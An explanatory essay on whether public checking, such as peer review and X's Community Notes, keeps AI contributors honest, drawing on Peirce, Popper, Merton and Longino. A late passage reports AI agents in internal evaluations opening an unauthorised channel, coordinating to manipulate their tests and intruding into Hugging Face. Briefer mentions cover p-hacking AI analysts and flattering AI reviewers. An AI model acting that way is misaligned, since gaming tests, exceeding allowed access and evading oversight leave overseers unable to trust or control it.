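# AI systems as participants in communities of inquiry and peer review

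## What does it mean for an AI system to take part in a community of inquiry?

A community of inquiry is a group that settles questions through public claims, evidence and mutual criticism under shared rules. The idea comes from the American pragmatist philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce, who had working scientists in mind, and John Dewey, who extended it to education. A research field is the usual example. Other examples are the volunteers who write Wikipedia and the programmers who maintain an open-source software project, whose code anyone may read and offer to change. A more recent one is Community Notes, where users of the social network X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. People in all these groups constantly make mistakes, but others can see the mistakes and have a recognised way to object.

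Peer review is one such procedure. A researcher sends a manuscript to a journal or conference, and an editor asks other specialists to report its errors and weaknesses. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it, or sends it back for changes. Checking can continue after publication, when readers may fail to reproduce a result, publish a criticism, or press for a retraction, the formal withdrawal of a paper. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that science done by machines should treat publication as a provisional judgment and distinguish a paper's publication from the current standing of its claims.

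AI systems now contribute to communities of inquiry. Whether taking part makes them easier to keep honest than an AI system working alone for one person is partly an empirical question. It is easy to muddle, because "taking part" can mean anything from fixing an author's grammar to running an account that posts hundreds of notes a day.

Most of the systems discussed here are built on a language model. Developers make one by training a program on an enormous amount of text until it can predict how a text continues, then training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. What the model learns is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use it. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that can also search the web, run code, post to an account, and work through many steps towards a goal. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic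 Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) use the term "epistemic AI agent" for a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and changes the information people rely on. They define the term by what the system does and leave open whether it has beliefs.

"AI participant" is a broader term for any AI system whose contributions enter a community's own process of checking, under its own account or a person's. A chatbot that wrote half of a submitted manuscript counts, even though it never acted on its own. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the AI participant and can change or stop it, and need not be the company that trained the model. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, count academic researchers and independent developers among those who run AI writers on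 X. Such operators can rewrite the system's instructions or shut it down, but often cannot retrain the underlying model.

### Embedded and standalone use

An AI system is embedded when others in a community can inspect, contest and reverse its output, and standalone when only the user or the operator can. Whether a particular use is embedded or standalone depends on who sees the output before it takes effect, who can reverse it, and who is accountable for it.

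Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and acts on the reply is using it standalone. Nobody else checks the answer first, the dose can't be undone, and the person who took it bears the consequences. By contrast, when an AI account writes a note on X, volunteers rate the note before it is shown to everyone, and their ratings can later remove it. The account must also have a verified email address and phone number.

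Many cases fall in between, and the three answers can differ within a single case. If an author posts an AI-drafted paper online without review, anyone may criticise it, but no specialist has vetted it and the author largely decides whether to withdraw it. An agent with permission to change a project's code directly leaves a public history that others can roll back, but each change takes effect before anyone has reviewed it. A memo that a chatbot drafted and three colleagues read is slightly embedded, but only within one office.

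People can also have the right to inspect something without anyone doing so. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes on X that did not yet have a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for general display. A very large pool of people could have criticized those notes, but the notes had received little criticism.

Törnberg points out that human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations to hold people accountable, while an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent. He concludes that accountability must rest with identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what each agent did and which model produced it. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI research agents that he designed and runs, follows this principle. This leaves open whether an AI system could itself bear responsibility.

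### Four roles

An AI system's role is hardest to see from outside when it drafts text under a person's name. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing help from a language model. The usual convention is for people to disclose the help and take responsibility for the whole paper. Törnberg's essay includes such a declaration, covering ChatGPT's part in language editing and restructuring. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou asks for more detail than this, saying that scientists should state exactly how AI contributed and which tools they used, and must stand behind the work. If a passage is faulty, critics address the human author, who may or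 may not do anything about the system that supplied it.

An AI participant can contribute from its own labelled account. Wikipedia's bots have long done so, and X marks AI-written notes with purple text on the form that raters fill in. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) sets out the division of labour used on X, in which people and AI systems both write notes but only people rate them. Labelling lets a community track the account's record and set conditions for it that would not apply to a person.

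AI systems also review other people's work. Zou and his collaborators gave human reviewers AI assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews, and he helped organise Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems were both authors and reviewers. By his account, AI reviewers do best at catching errors that anyone can verify, such as a number in a table that differs from the number in the text. They are weaker at judging whether a finding is new or important, and some of their judgments on this border on flattery. Since reviewers are supposed to catch errors, an AI reviewer's mistakes can let other mistakes through. Törnberg's answer is to have the reviews reviewed too.

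Finally, an AI system may take part undisclosed, so that the community believes it is dealing with one or more people. A referee might submit a chatbot's report as his own, or an operator might run twenty accounts that agree with each other. Marchal and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, in which agents produce material that seems to come from independent sources. They suggest giving agents verifiable credentials, which are cryptographically secured markers that could identify the owner and the model version, though they add that such data could also be used for surveillance. There is no sharp boundary between undisclosed participation and ordinary drafting help, so each community has to draw the line in its own rules. Good numbers are harder to get for this role than for any other because the participation is hidden.

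### Honesty and correctability as things to measure

Honesty in a person usually involves sincerity, but for an AI system it is more useful to define honesty by conduct that an outsider can check. An honest system does not invent evidence, make claims that contradict the evidence it has, or operate under a false identity. A system that repeats an error from a respectable reference book can still be honest by this standard, while one that makes up a source is not, even if its claim is true.

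To measure how often language models invent sources, Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it in full. They then searched four bibliographic indexes for every title the models gave. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the search could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The models had no web search, which many people's everyday tools do have, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to ordinary use. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that search does not remove the problem.

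The rate of invented references in such a test depends on whether refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. Among the responses where it did answer, 21.3% were inventions. Declining is honest when a system cannot supply a real reference, but it helps the person asking less. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages they were attached to, so a model could score perfectly and still cite real papers that do not support its claims.

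Correctability is how many errors people find, how fast, with how much effort, and whether the errors recur. Peer review can miss errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences that found invented references in 295, all of them published. The share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

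When someone finds an error, somebody still has to act on the objection. In February 2026, X began letting an AI system draft certain Community Notes and revise them using raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, using a language model to judge which suggestions were incorporated into the next version. They found that 37.7% of criticisms of a note's sources were incorporated, compared with 1.2% of value judgments. A low rate is not always a fault, because nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable. A more troubling finding is that only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth.

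### Correcting the record and correcting the contributor

Correcting the record means removing or repairing a faulty contribution, such as by retracting a paper, reverting an edit or deleting a note, while correcting the contributor means changing what the AI participant will do next time. With people the two often go together, since an author who has had to retract a paper is likely to remember it. With language models, correcting the record does not by itself change what the model will do next time.

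Because its weights are fixed, an agent that works out a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain in *Learning on the Job*. They propose an external memory, in which the agent saves a short lesson after each task and can look it up later. In a test on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each, corrections saved in memory raised the average success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.248 to 0.397. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The test was also generous, because after a failure the agent received the verified solution to a task it was about to face again, and about three in five attempts still failed. Corrections can therefore carry over, but a deployed system may need a lot of help to use them.

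Memory can also keep an AI system from accepting corrections. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes how a model can confidently repeat a wrong conclusion after being corrected, because its compressed memory kept the conclusion but dropped the evidence needed to revise it. In the tests reported in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), systems whose precomputed memory had not been properly rebuilt repeated outdated facts on most items, even when given the correction. Wording an update so that it named the question it answered helped a great deal, but it helped false updates nearly as much. An open channel for correcting an AI participant can therefore also be used to corrupt it.

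An operator can also give the system new instructions, add a filter, retrain it, or switch it off. A community can often correct its own record without help, but it can't change the system unless the operator acts or has built something that responds to criticism automatically.

### The same false claim in two places

Suppose a photograph of a flooded airport spreads online after a storm. It is genuine and was taken that morning. An AI system says it dates from 2017 and cites a newspaper article that does not exist.

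In a private chat, one person reads this. She may click the link, find nothing there and tell the system it is wrong, or she may believe what she read and tell her friends, who will never see the link. Nobody else can object, and the operator has no particular reason to look at that conversation among millions.

If she does correct it, the effect depends on her settings. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can carry relevant details from one chat into later ones, though it does not keep everything, so she may get a better answer the next day. Her correction does not help a stranger who asks about the same photograph, and her friends won't hear about it unless she tells them. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on, so the correction could influence a future model, but she has no way to trace it.

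Now suppose an AI writer on X puts the same claim into a public note. To gain admission, the writer must already have shown that at least 95% of its fifty most recent trial notes had working links. Two of the fifty notes can still have dead links, and a link to a real but irrelevant page would pass. The largest AI writer, which the Community Notes team runs, also compares screenshots of the cited pages with the post before it submits a note, but other operators do not have to do this.

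If the note gets through, any rater can follow the link, mark the note unhelpful and give poor sourcing as the reason. Raters who have earned the right to write notes, by rating enough earlier ones successfully, can also propose a better one. The note reaches the general public only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. The team's writer checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three, so the claim may be gone before most users could have seen it. The claim may also survive, because raters judge whether a note is helpful, and a crisp note that cites a plausible newspaper could get good ratings from people who never click the link.

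The next morning the model's weights are unchanged. But the team's writer checks each new draft against its hundred most recent rejected or deleted notes, and drops any draft that repeats a recognisable mistake. The note about the flooded airport stays on that list until a hundred newer failures replace it. The deletion also lowers the account's success rate, which limits how many notes it may submit. The team trains one of its writing models on data from past notes and ratings, so the episode could also affect a later version. An AI writer with a different operator has its own list of failures, or none, and can repeat the claim about 2017 that afternoon, as can the same model in someone else's private chat.

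## Why might a community keep an AI system honest?

The main reason to think a community might keep an AI system honest comes from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* names John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper as earlier writers the field still draws on. Roughly, the argument is that science is reliable because scientists check each other's claims, and that any one scientist's honesty or impartiality matters much less. If so, an AI system of doubtful honesty might still do honest work in a community that checks its claims.

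### Checking as a social practice

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce rejected René Descartes's view that whatever a person is clearly convinced of is true. He called it "most pernicious" to make single individuals the judges of truth, and remarked that metaphysicians who did so agreed only that they had reached certainty. In the successful sciences, a new theory stays on probation until the people competent to judge it agree. If careful and candid people examine a theory and reject it, its author ought to start doubting it too.

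Nine years later Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief*, compared four ways of settling an opinion. The simplest is tenacity, which means picking an answer, repeating it, and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Tenacity fails because people meet others who think differently and begin to see that those opinions may be as good as their own. Belief then has to be settled for the whole community. A state or church can do this by authority, using teaching, censorship and punishment, until some people notice that people in other countries and centuries believed other things. Philosophers have tried adopting whatever seems agreeable to reason, which Peirce thought made inquiry a matter of fashion. The fourth method, science, is the only one that tests opinions against something nobody's opinion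 can alter, and in his view the only one that has a right and a wrong way to apply it.

Peirce did not think agreement alone made a statement true, since people can also agree out of fear. *Science Beyond the Self*, a study of his social epistemology, interprets him as saying that a statement is true when the community of inquirers agrees on it after an indefinitely long examination. No actual community has completed such an examination, so any community's current consensus can be wrong.

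Peirce's account of tenacity fits standalone chatbot use well. Marchal and colleagues warn that a personalised agent may flatter its users and confirm their biases. A person who talks mainly to such an agent meets less of the disagreement that, according to Peirce, makes tenacity hard to keep up.

The philosopher Karl Popper went further in separating objectivity from the character of scientists. In a passage of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* reproduced in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he attributes objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". A scientist may be sure that his theory is unassailable, but his competitors will take that as a challenge. They can settle the matter with public evidence, meaning observations or experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. Popper says little here about who runs the journals or decides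 which challenges get a hearing. Jarvie (2023), in *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, regards this neglect of institutions and power as a gap in Popper's work generally.

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists hold each other to. They should judge claims by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them; share findings openly as common property; act disinterestedly; and practise organised scepticism, which means suspending judgment and examining beliefs by evidence and logic. Merton thought fraud was almost absent from science, but he saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually moral. He attributed the near absence of fraud to "rigorous policing" by fellow experts who could verify the results.

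Merton gave no count of frauds, and a community that seldom looked for fraud would find little. His comparison with other professions is more useful. Doctors and lawyers deal with clients who cannot judge their work and so are easier to deceive, while scientists answer mostly to other scientists. He expected quackery to flourish wherever experts address the public and their peers lose control over them. A chatbot that answers a layperson's medical question is in the doctor's position, but it has no colleagues to check its answers.

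Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, asked what a community needs for criticism to do this work. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists her four norms:

- The community has established venues for criticism.
- Critics appeal to shared, public standards.
- The community is sensitive to criticism, so that its beliefs change in response (Longino calls this uptake).
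- Qualified members have equal intellectual authority. Longino later called this "tempered" equality, because expertise still counts.

She argues for varied membership because people rarely notice the background assumptions they share. In one of her examples, anthropologists who assumed that male hunting drove human evolution saw the chipped stones left by early humans as hunting tools, while others who started from women's gathering saw them as tools for preparing plants. Nobody could settle the dispute by examining the stones until someone had pointed out the assumption.

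Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, found Helen Longino's positive account fruitful but thought her pluralism, the view that more than one account of the same thing may be acceptable, was unclear and poorly motivated. That dispute matters when a community asks an AI system for a theory, but much less for honesty in the narrow sense of not inventing evidence, since no reasonable pluralist would accept a nonexistent newspaper article as evidence.

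### How ambition can serve truth

Merton saw that science makes use of scientists' desire for recognition. A scientist who publishes a discovery gives up nearly all rights to it and keeps only the esteem of other scientists. Publication is the only way to earn that esteem, so ambitious scientists have a reason to expose their work to critics. They also have a reason to cheat, and Merton credited verification with stopping them.

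In *Science as a Process* (1988), the philosopher David Hull gave another reason for scientists to police fraud in particular, because they build on each other's results. Someone who fabricates a result harms everyone who uses it, while a plagiarist harms the person whose work he copies. Scientists therefore punish fabrication more severely than plagiarism, and they check most carefully the claims that their own next paper depends on.

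Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that the pursuit of credit can also spread researchers across different approaches. Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and the favoured method has a 60% chance of success whether nine or ten of them use it. If each picks the method most likely to work, all ten choose it. But if each wants to be the discoverer, the favoured method gives each of them only a 6% chance, a tenth of 60%. Suppose a neglected method has a 10% chance of success with one chemist working on it. If she switches to it, she has about a 7% chance of being the discoverer, even if she loses half the races in which both methods succeed. She switches to improve her own chance of credit, and this raises the community's chance of an answer from 60% to 64%.

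All this works only to the extent that what earns credit correlates with truth. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, applies a standard result from economics: when people are rewarded for a visible sign of quality because quality itself is hard to observe, they shift effort towards the sign. If a journal favours papers whose results hold up under many small changes to the analysis, it may get more such papers and fewer good theories. An AI system trained to win approval could make the same shift, perhaps faster.

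### Four conditions

Together, these writers suggest that a community can keep a contributor honest if contributions are open, critics make different errors, criticism leads to change, and the contributor has something to lose. They assumed that the contributor was human, and it is unclear how much of the argument depends on that.

The requirement that contributions be open draws on Popper's public evidence, Merton's rule against secrecy and Longino's venues for criticism. Openness has to cover what an author left out as well as what they wrote. Peirce gives the case of a cholera patient who recovers after a doctor bleeds him. The recovery looks like weak evidence for bleeding, but it is no evidence at all if the doctor knew of a hundred other trials and never reported them. AI agents make this problem worse because they can analyse the same data in hundreds of ways and report one. Hullman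 cites an experiment in which an instruction in capital letters to support the hypothesis led AI analysts to aggressive p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Critics therefore need the agent's log along with its conclusion. An AI system can meet these requirements, and its logs are probably easier to get than a person's. Critics can also check whether its links work, just as they would for a human author.

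Critics need to be prone to different errors than the author, which follows from Longino's point about background assumptions and, less directly, from Popper's point about competitors. An AI author can meet this requirement as long as its critics do not share its blind spots. Human critics may be well placed to catch an AI author's errors if AI systems tend to go wrong in ways that people do not, but they may miss those errors if years of reading human work have taught them to trust fluent prose.

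Longino uses "uptake" to mean that criticism leads to change. Uptake depends on shared standards, another of her conditions, because an objection that appeals to no common standard gives nobody a reason to act. The AI system that drafts notes on X acted on criticisms of its sources far more often than on value judgments. A community can strike out a machine's claim as easily as a person's, but Peirce also wanted the author to come to doubt the claim. A person may do this on reading the objection, whereas an AI participant usually needs its operator to change something. An AI author can therefore meet this condition only if someone who can change it pays attention to the criticism.

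AI systems tend to have less to lose from dishonesty than human scientists do. Scientists fear disgrace, in Merton's account, and losing the trust of colleagues who use their results, in Hull's. A language model has no career, and agents have little reputation to lose because, as Törnberg stresses, they are easy to copy or replace. Copying also undermines Longino's equality of authority, since one operator could run a thousand agents and claim a voice for each.

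Merton distinguished scientists' motives from the institution's control over them, and thought the same controls could work on people with very different motives. They might also work on an AI system that fears nothing, if it reliably makes fewer false claims when such claims would lose it access. The operator could bear the loss instead, but whether either arrangement works is disputed.

A community can still find and remove false claims through inspection and criticism when contributors lose nothing by being wrong, but the prospect of a penalty reduces how many false claims they submit. Without a penalty, a contributor can keep submitting them, and critics must spend time on each one.

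### The arithmetic of many checkers

Peirce thought that philosophers should trust many varied arguments more than any single conclusive one. He said reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres may be slender if they are numerous and well connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. He was writing about arguments, but the comparison also applies to checkers.

Suppose that checkers work independently and each has probability p of finding a given error. The probability that k checkers all miss it is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, an error has a 70% chance of getting past one checker, 49% of getting past two and about 17% of getting past five. Thirteen checkers bring it just below 1%, even though none of them is good at the job alone.

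Each step of that calculation needs an assumption that real communities often break:

- All k people actually check. Many undecided notes on X had few ratings, and people may check less carefully when they expect others to do it.
- Every error is equally easy to find. If half of a system's errors are invisible to everyone in the community, about half survive however many people look. Hullman separates integrity checks, for such things as plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials, from judgments of a work's scientific value. Machines already do the former well, so p may be high for an invented source and low for a bad theory.
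- The checkers miss errors independently, whereas checkers with correlated errors catch fewer than the formula predicts.
- Nobody raises a false alarm. If each checker wrongly objects to one sound contribution in ten, five checkers give a sound contribution a 41% chance of at least one mistaken objection.
- Someone acts on every error found. If authors and editors act on only half of them, an error's chance of surviving five checkers rises from 17% to 58%.

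The number of contributions also affects how many errors survive. Suppose a community can manage 500 readings a week. If it receives 100 contributions with one error each, it can read each one five times, and about 17 errors survive. If AI participants raise the number of contributions to 500, it can read each one only once, and about 350 errors survive, roughly twenty times as many for the same amount of reading. Hullman describes how this could become a spiral in peer review, where overloaded reviewers judge less reliably and so encourage authors to submit more poor work.

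Some of these assumptions are partly within a community's control. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgment before the reviewers see one another's. He cites formal models in which more communication can make a group settle on an answer too early. A community that wants independent criticism may have to keep its critics apart at first and let them argue afterwards.

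### Making AI systems falsifiable

Marchal and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, base a proposal for AI agents on much of this tradition. They point out that human experts are credible partly because of the institutions around them, including peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. Improving the model is therefore not enough, and developers and public institutions must also build checks and incentives like these around it.

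They propose "falsifiability pipelines" for the agents. An agent should present its claims in a form that lets others prove them wrong. On request, it should supply an audit trail of its evidence, the tools it used, how it vetted its sources and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also state what conditions would invalidate its conclusion. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper. The system that misdated the flooded airport would have to produce the newspaper article and perhaps add that an original photograph taken this morning would refute its claim, so that a critic would know what to look for.

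A language model's account of its own reasoning may be a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and hope that researchers will learn to trace the computation inside a model, though they say such methods may not scale to the largest systems. The problem seems less serious for correcting the record, since a rater can open a link and search for an earlier copy of a photograph without knowing why the model chose 2017. An engineer who wants to stop the model from repeating the mistake needs the true explanation more.

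Their plans for the environment in which AI systems work range from technical standards to public funding. Agents that consult one another would log each query and answer in a standard format, and nobody could alter the logs afterwards. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs and give a verdict, keeping a log of its own. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of reference material that people have vetted. The public would help decide how much error to tolerate in agents that work unsupervised in fields such as medicine or law. Developers might also publicly log significant model updates and retract outputs that turn out to be false. A community could then see whether its criticism had changed the system itself, which it can rarely do now.

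Marchal and colleagues report no trial of these arrangements, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. Records of origin show who made a claim, but not whether it is true. Readers may ignore a long explanation, or trust the system more just because it offers one. The scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. It also does more for openness than to give the contributor a stake in being right. The closest it comes to a personal penalty is a suggestion that an agent's reward, the score that training pushes it to increase, could fall when it reaches a goal by misleading a person or another agent.

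### The case for correcting AI systems in private

Only a developer can impose a penalty of that sort, and it can do so without the public. This makes correction by developers a serious alternative to relying on communities. Before releasing a model, a developer can ask it the same question thousands of times, compare the answers with known facts, and retrain the model where it fails. It could also run a test for invented references, like the one by Topaz and colleagues, before every release. After release, it can search logs for similar failures. A successful repair reaches every copy of the model, whereas raters on X who get a false note deleted have corrected only that note. If more checkers help, the developer can pay for them instead of waiting for volunteers.

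Private correction can also handle cases that are unsuitable for community review. Most people would not want strangers to review their medical questions, and publishing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. A developer can also filter out mistaken or malicious feedback before a system learns from it.

A developer cannot easily get an outside view of its own assumptions. If nobody on its staff thinks to test for a certain failure, running more of its existing tests won't reveal it. The company also has a commercial interest in the results and decides who sees them. Peirce complained that under the method of authority the only test is what the state thinks, so the state can never be using the method wrongly. A developer that designs and grades its own tests and keeps them secret is in a similar position, even if its staff are sincere. Outsiders can't tell from the company's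 assurances whether it has been careful.

Private tests can also be unreliable. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to learn more about how the evaluation worked.

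The episode is awkward for both sides. It shows that a developer can lose control of an examination it runs itself, but the agents were also doing much of what a research community does. They shared discoveries, divided up tasks and developed common conventions, and this cooperation helped them defeat the check. The cooperation Popper described among scientists was both friendly and hostile, whereas these agents had a common interest in the result and no public to answer to.

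Private and public correction can work together, as they do when the Community Notes team trains a writing model on past ratings. Researchers could measure which corrects more errors and what resources each requires. Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of AI agents the same tasks, including manuscripts with planted errors, under different rules. One group could face public critics while a developer privately tested and retrained another. Researchers could then test both groups on errors that neither the critics nor the developer had seen.

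## What happened when AI writers joined a public fact-checking system?

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes in Community Notes, and volunteers rate these notes under the same rules as notes people write. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that turns ratings into decisions, so outsiders can check the results. The news site Indicator calls the program the world's largest live experiment in automated fact-checking. It falls short of the matched experiment that Törnberg proposed because human and AI writers choose their posts differently, rather than being assigned them at random.

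### How a note reaches the public

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Raters mark each proposed note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0, and they can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "opinion or speculation". If the note earns helpful status, X shows it under the post to everyone. It can also earn unhelpful status or stay undecided. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that 9.4% of notes written since the start of 2024 had helpful status and 87.1% were undecided.

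With a simple majority vote, whichever political camp had more raters could decide what everyone sees. X instead uses matrix factorisation, a technique that explains a large table of ratings with a few hidden numbers for each rater and each note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main model, which predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

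Here μ is the general level of all ratings, i_u is how generous this rater tends to be, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's viewpoint. The system infers viewpoints from which raters have agreed with each other, without being given anyone's politics, and in practice they line up closely with left and right. The note's score is i_n, the part of its helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint can't explain. To earn helpful status, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

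Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and their viewpoints are either +0.5 or −0.5. For a partisan note with a score of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.8, the model predicts a rating of 0.8 from raters at +0.5 and 0 from raters at −0.5. If nine out of ten raters are at +0.5, the average rating is 0.72. A neutral note with a score of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0 gets 0.7 from everybody. Only the neutral note passes, even though its average rating is slightly lower.

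The system estimates all these numbers together by finding the best fit to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty pulls a note's score towards zero, most strongly when the note has few ratings. In Laprevotte's derivation, the score equals r × k / (k + 8.97), where k is the number of ratings and r is the average amount by which they exceed what the rest of the model predicts. This has the same effect as starting each note with about nine ratings that exactly match that prediction. A note with r = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to pass, and one with r = 0.5 needs 36.

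This makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but good notes can wait a long time. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that met every other condition of the main model and found that a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But among the older notes in that third, 44.3% received no ratings after the first day from raters who had earned the right to write notes. The system recalculates scores every hour and locks a note's status after two weeks.

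### What an AI writer has to do

An AI writer starts with test notes that the public cannot see. X's instructions for developers require each note to include a source link and to classify the post as misleading or not. X checks that the links work and also applies two automated tests to the writer's fifty latest notes. In the first, at least 98% of the notes must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. In the second, a model called ClaimOpinion scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

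The admission exam is fairly easy, and it doesn't test whether a source supports the note. Miller and colleagues report that of the 65 accounts that started the process, only five failed on ClaimOpinion. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but published nothing. The remaining 32 wrote notes for raters.

After admission, X sets a daily limit according to the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / (helpful + unhelpful + undecided)

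A writer with 200 recent notes, of which 24 are helpful, 4 unhelpful and 172 undecided, has a hit rate of (24 − 4)/200, or 10%, and may submit 50 notes a day. With 44 helpful, 4 unhelpful and 152 undecided, the hit rate is 20% and the limit is 500 a day, the maximum. Doubling the hit rate multiplies the limit by ten because the limit rises faster at higher hit rates. It is 15 notes a day at 5% and 200 at 15%.

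A writer's limit can also fall. If raters judged ten of the first writer's undecided notes unhelpful, its hit rate would halve and its limit would drop from 50 notes a day to 15. If three of a writer's last five verdicts are unhelpful, its limit drops to five notes a day, regardless of its longer record. X uses the better of two hit rates, one for the last hundred notes and one for the last fourteen days. The fourteen-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer is not penalized for choosing posts that few people see.

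Most human contributors would do badly under these rules. On notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, people average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. Their hit rate, helpful minus unhelpful, is therefore 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to the minimum of five notes a day. The community holds AI participants to a stricter standard than its human members, and an AI writer's operator loses reach when raters reject its notes. This penalty is a fairly good substitute for a reputation, provided that the ratings reward the right things.

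### A false note about a protest

In October 2025 an AI writer made almost the same mistake as the imaginary AI writer that misdated a flooded airport. After MSNBC posted video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, an AI account named Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that the footage was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, both established that the video was new.

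The note never reached helpful status, so the rating system worked. But contributors can see proposed notes, and someone took a screenshot that spread. Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on it, which he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Critics need to see a draft to work on it, but in this case that visibility also allowed the error to spread. The AI account later posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistaken note.

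CJR found other errors that raters kept from the public. One AI note dated an event to September 2025 and said that this was after Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021. Blocking such a note doesn't fix the AI that wrote it, but some operators also improve their AI writers. Nathan Young, in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025), describes an early AI writer whose notes received more than 700,000 views in three weeks. He says its first version produced too many poor notes, and he improved it with a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions.

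### How raters judged the AI notes

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) offers the most careful comparison. Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, one model searched the web and X for evidence, and a second model decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The second model declined to write notes on about 36% of posts, usually because people were unlikely to see the post as misleading. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes by 42,521 raters.

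Raters gave the AI notes higher marks on average, even though the notes were labelled as AI-written. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was 0.098 among politically neutral raters, about 0.095 among left-leaning raters and about 0.012 among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker describe the advantage as holding across the political spectrum, which is true of the averages, though it was close to zero on the right. It also shrank towards both political extremes.

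Yet a smaller share of the AI notes earned the helpful status that makes a note public (13.07%, against 18.02% of the human notes). Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. At that time, an AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. Late notes get fewer ratings (a median of 22 for AI notes and 51 for human ones), and the scoring penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

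To correct for this, they kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a given post, and reran X's scoring. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes now scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of AI notes than human notes earned helpful status, 2.40% against 1.89%, but the difference could easily be chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest. Raters therefore slightly preferred the AI notes, which came from one system that its makers had spent a month refining.

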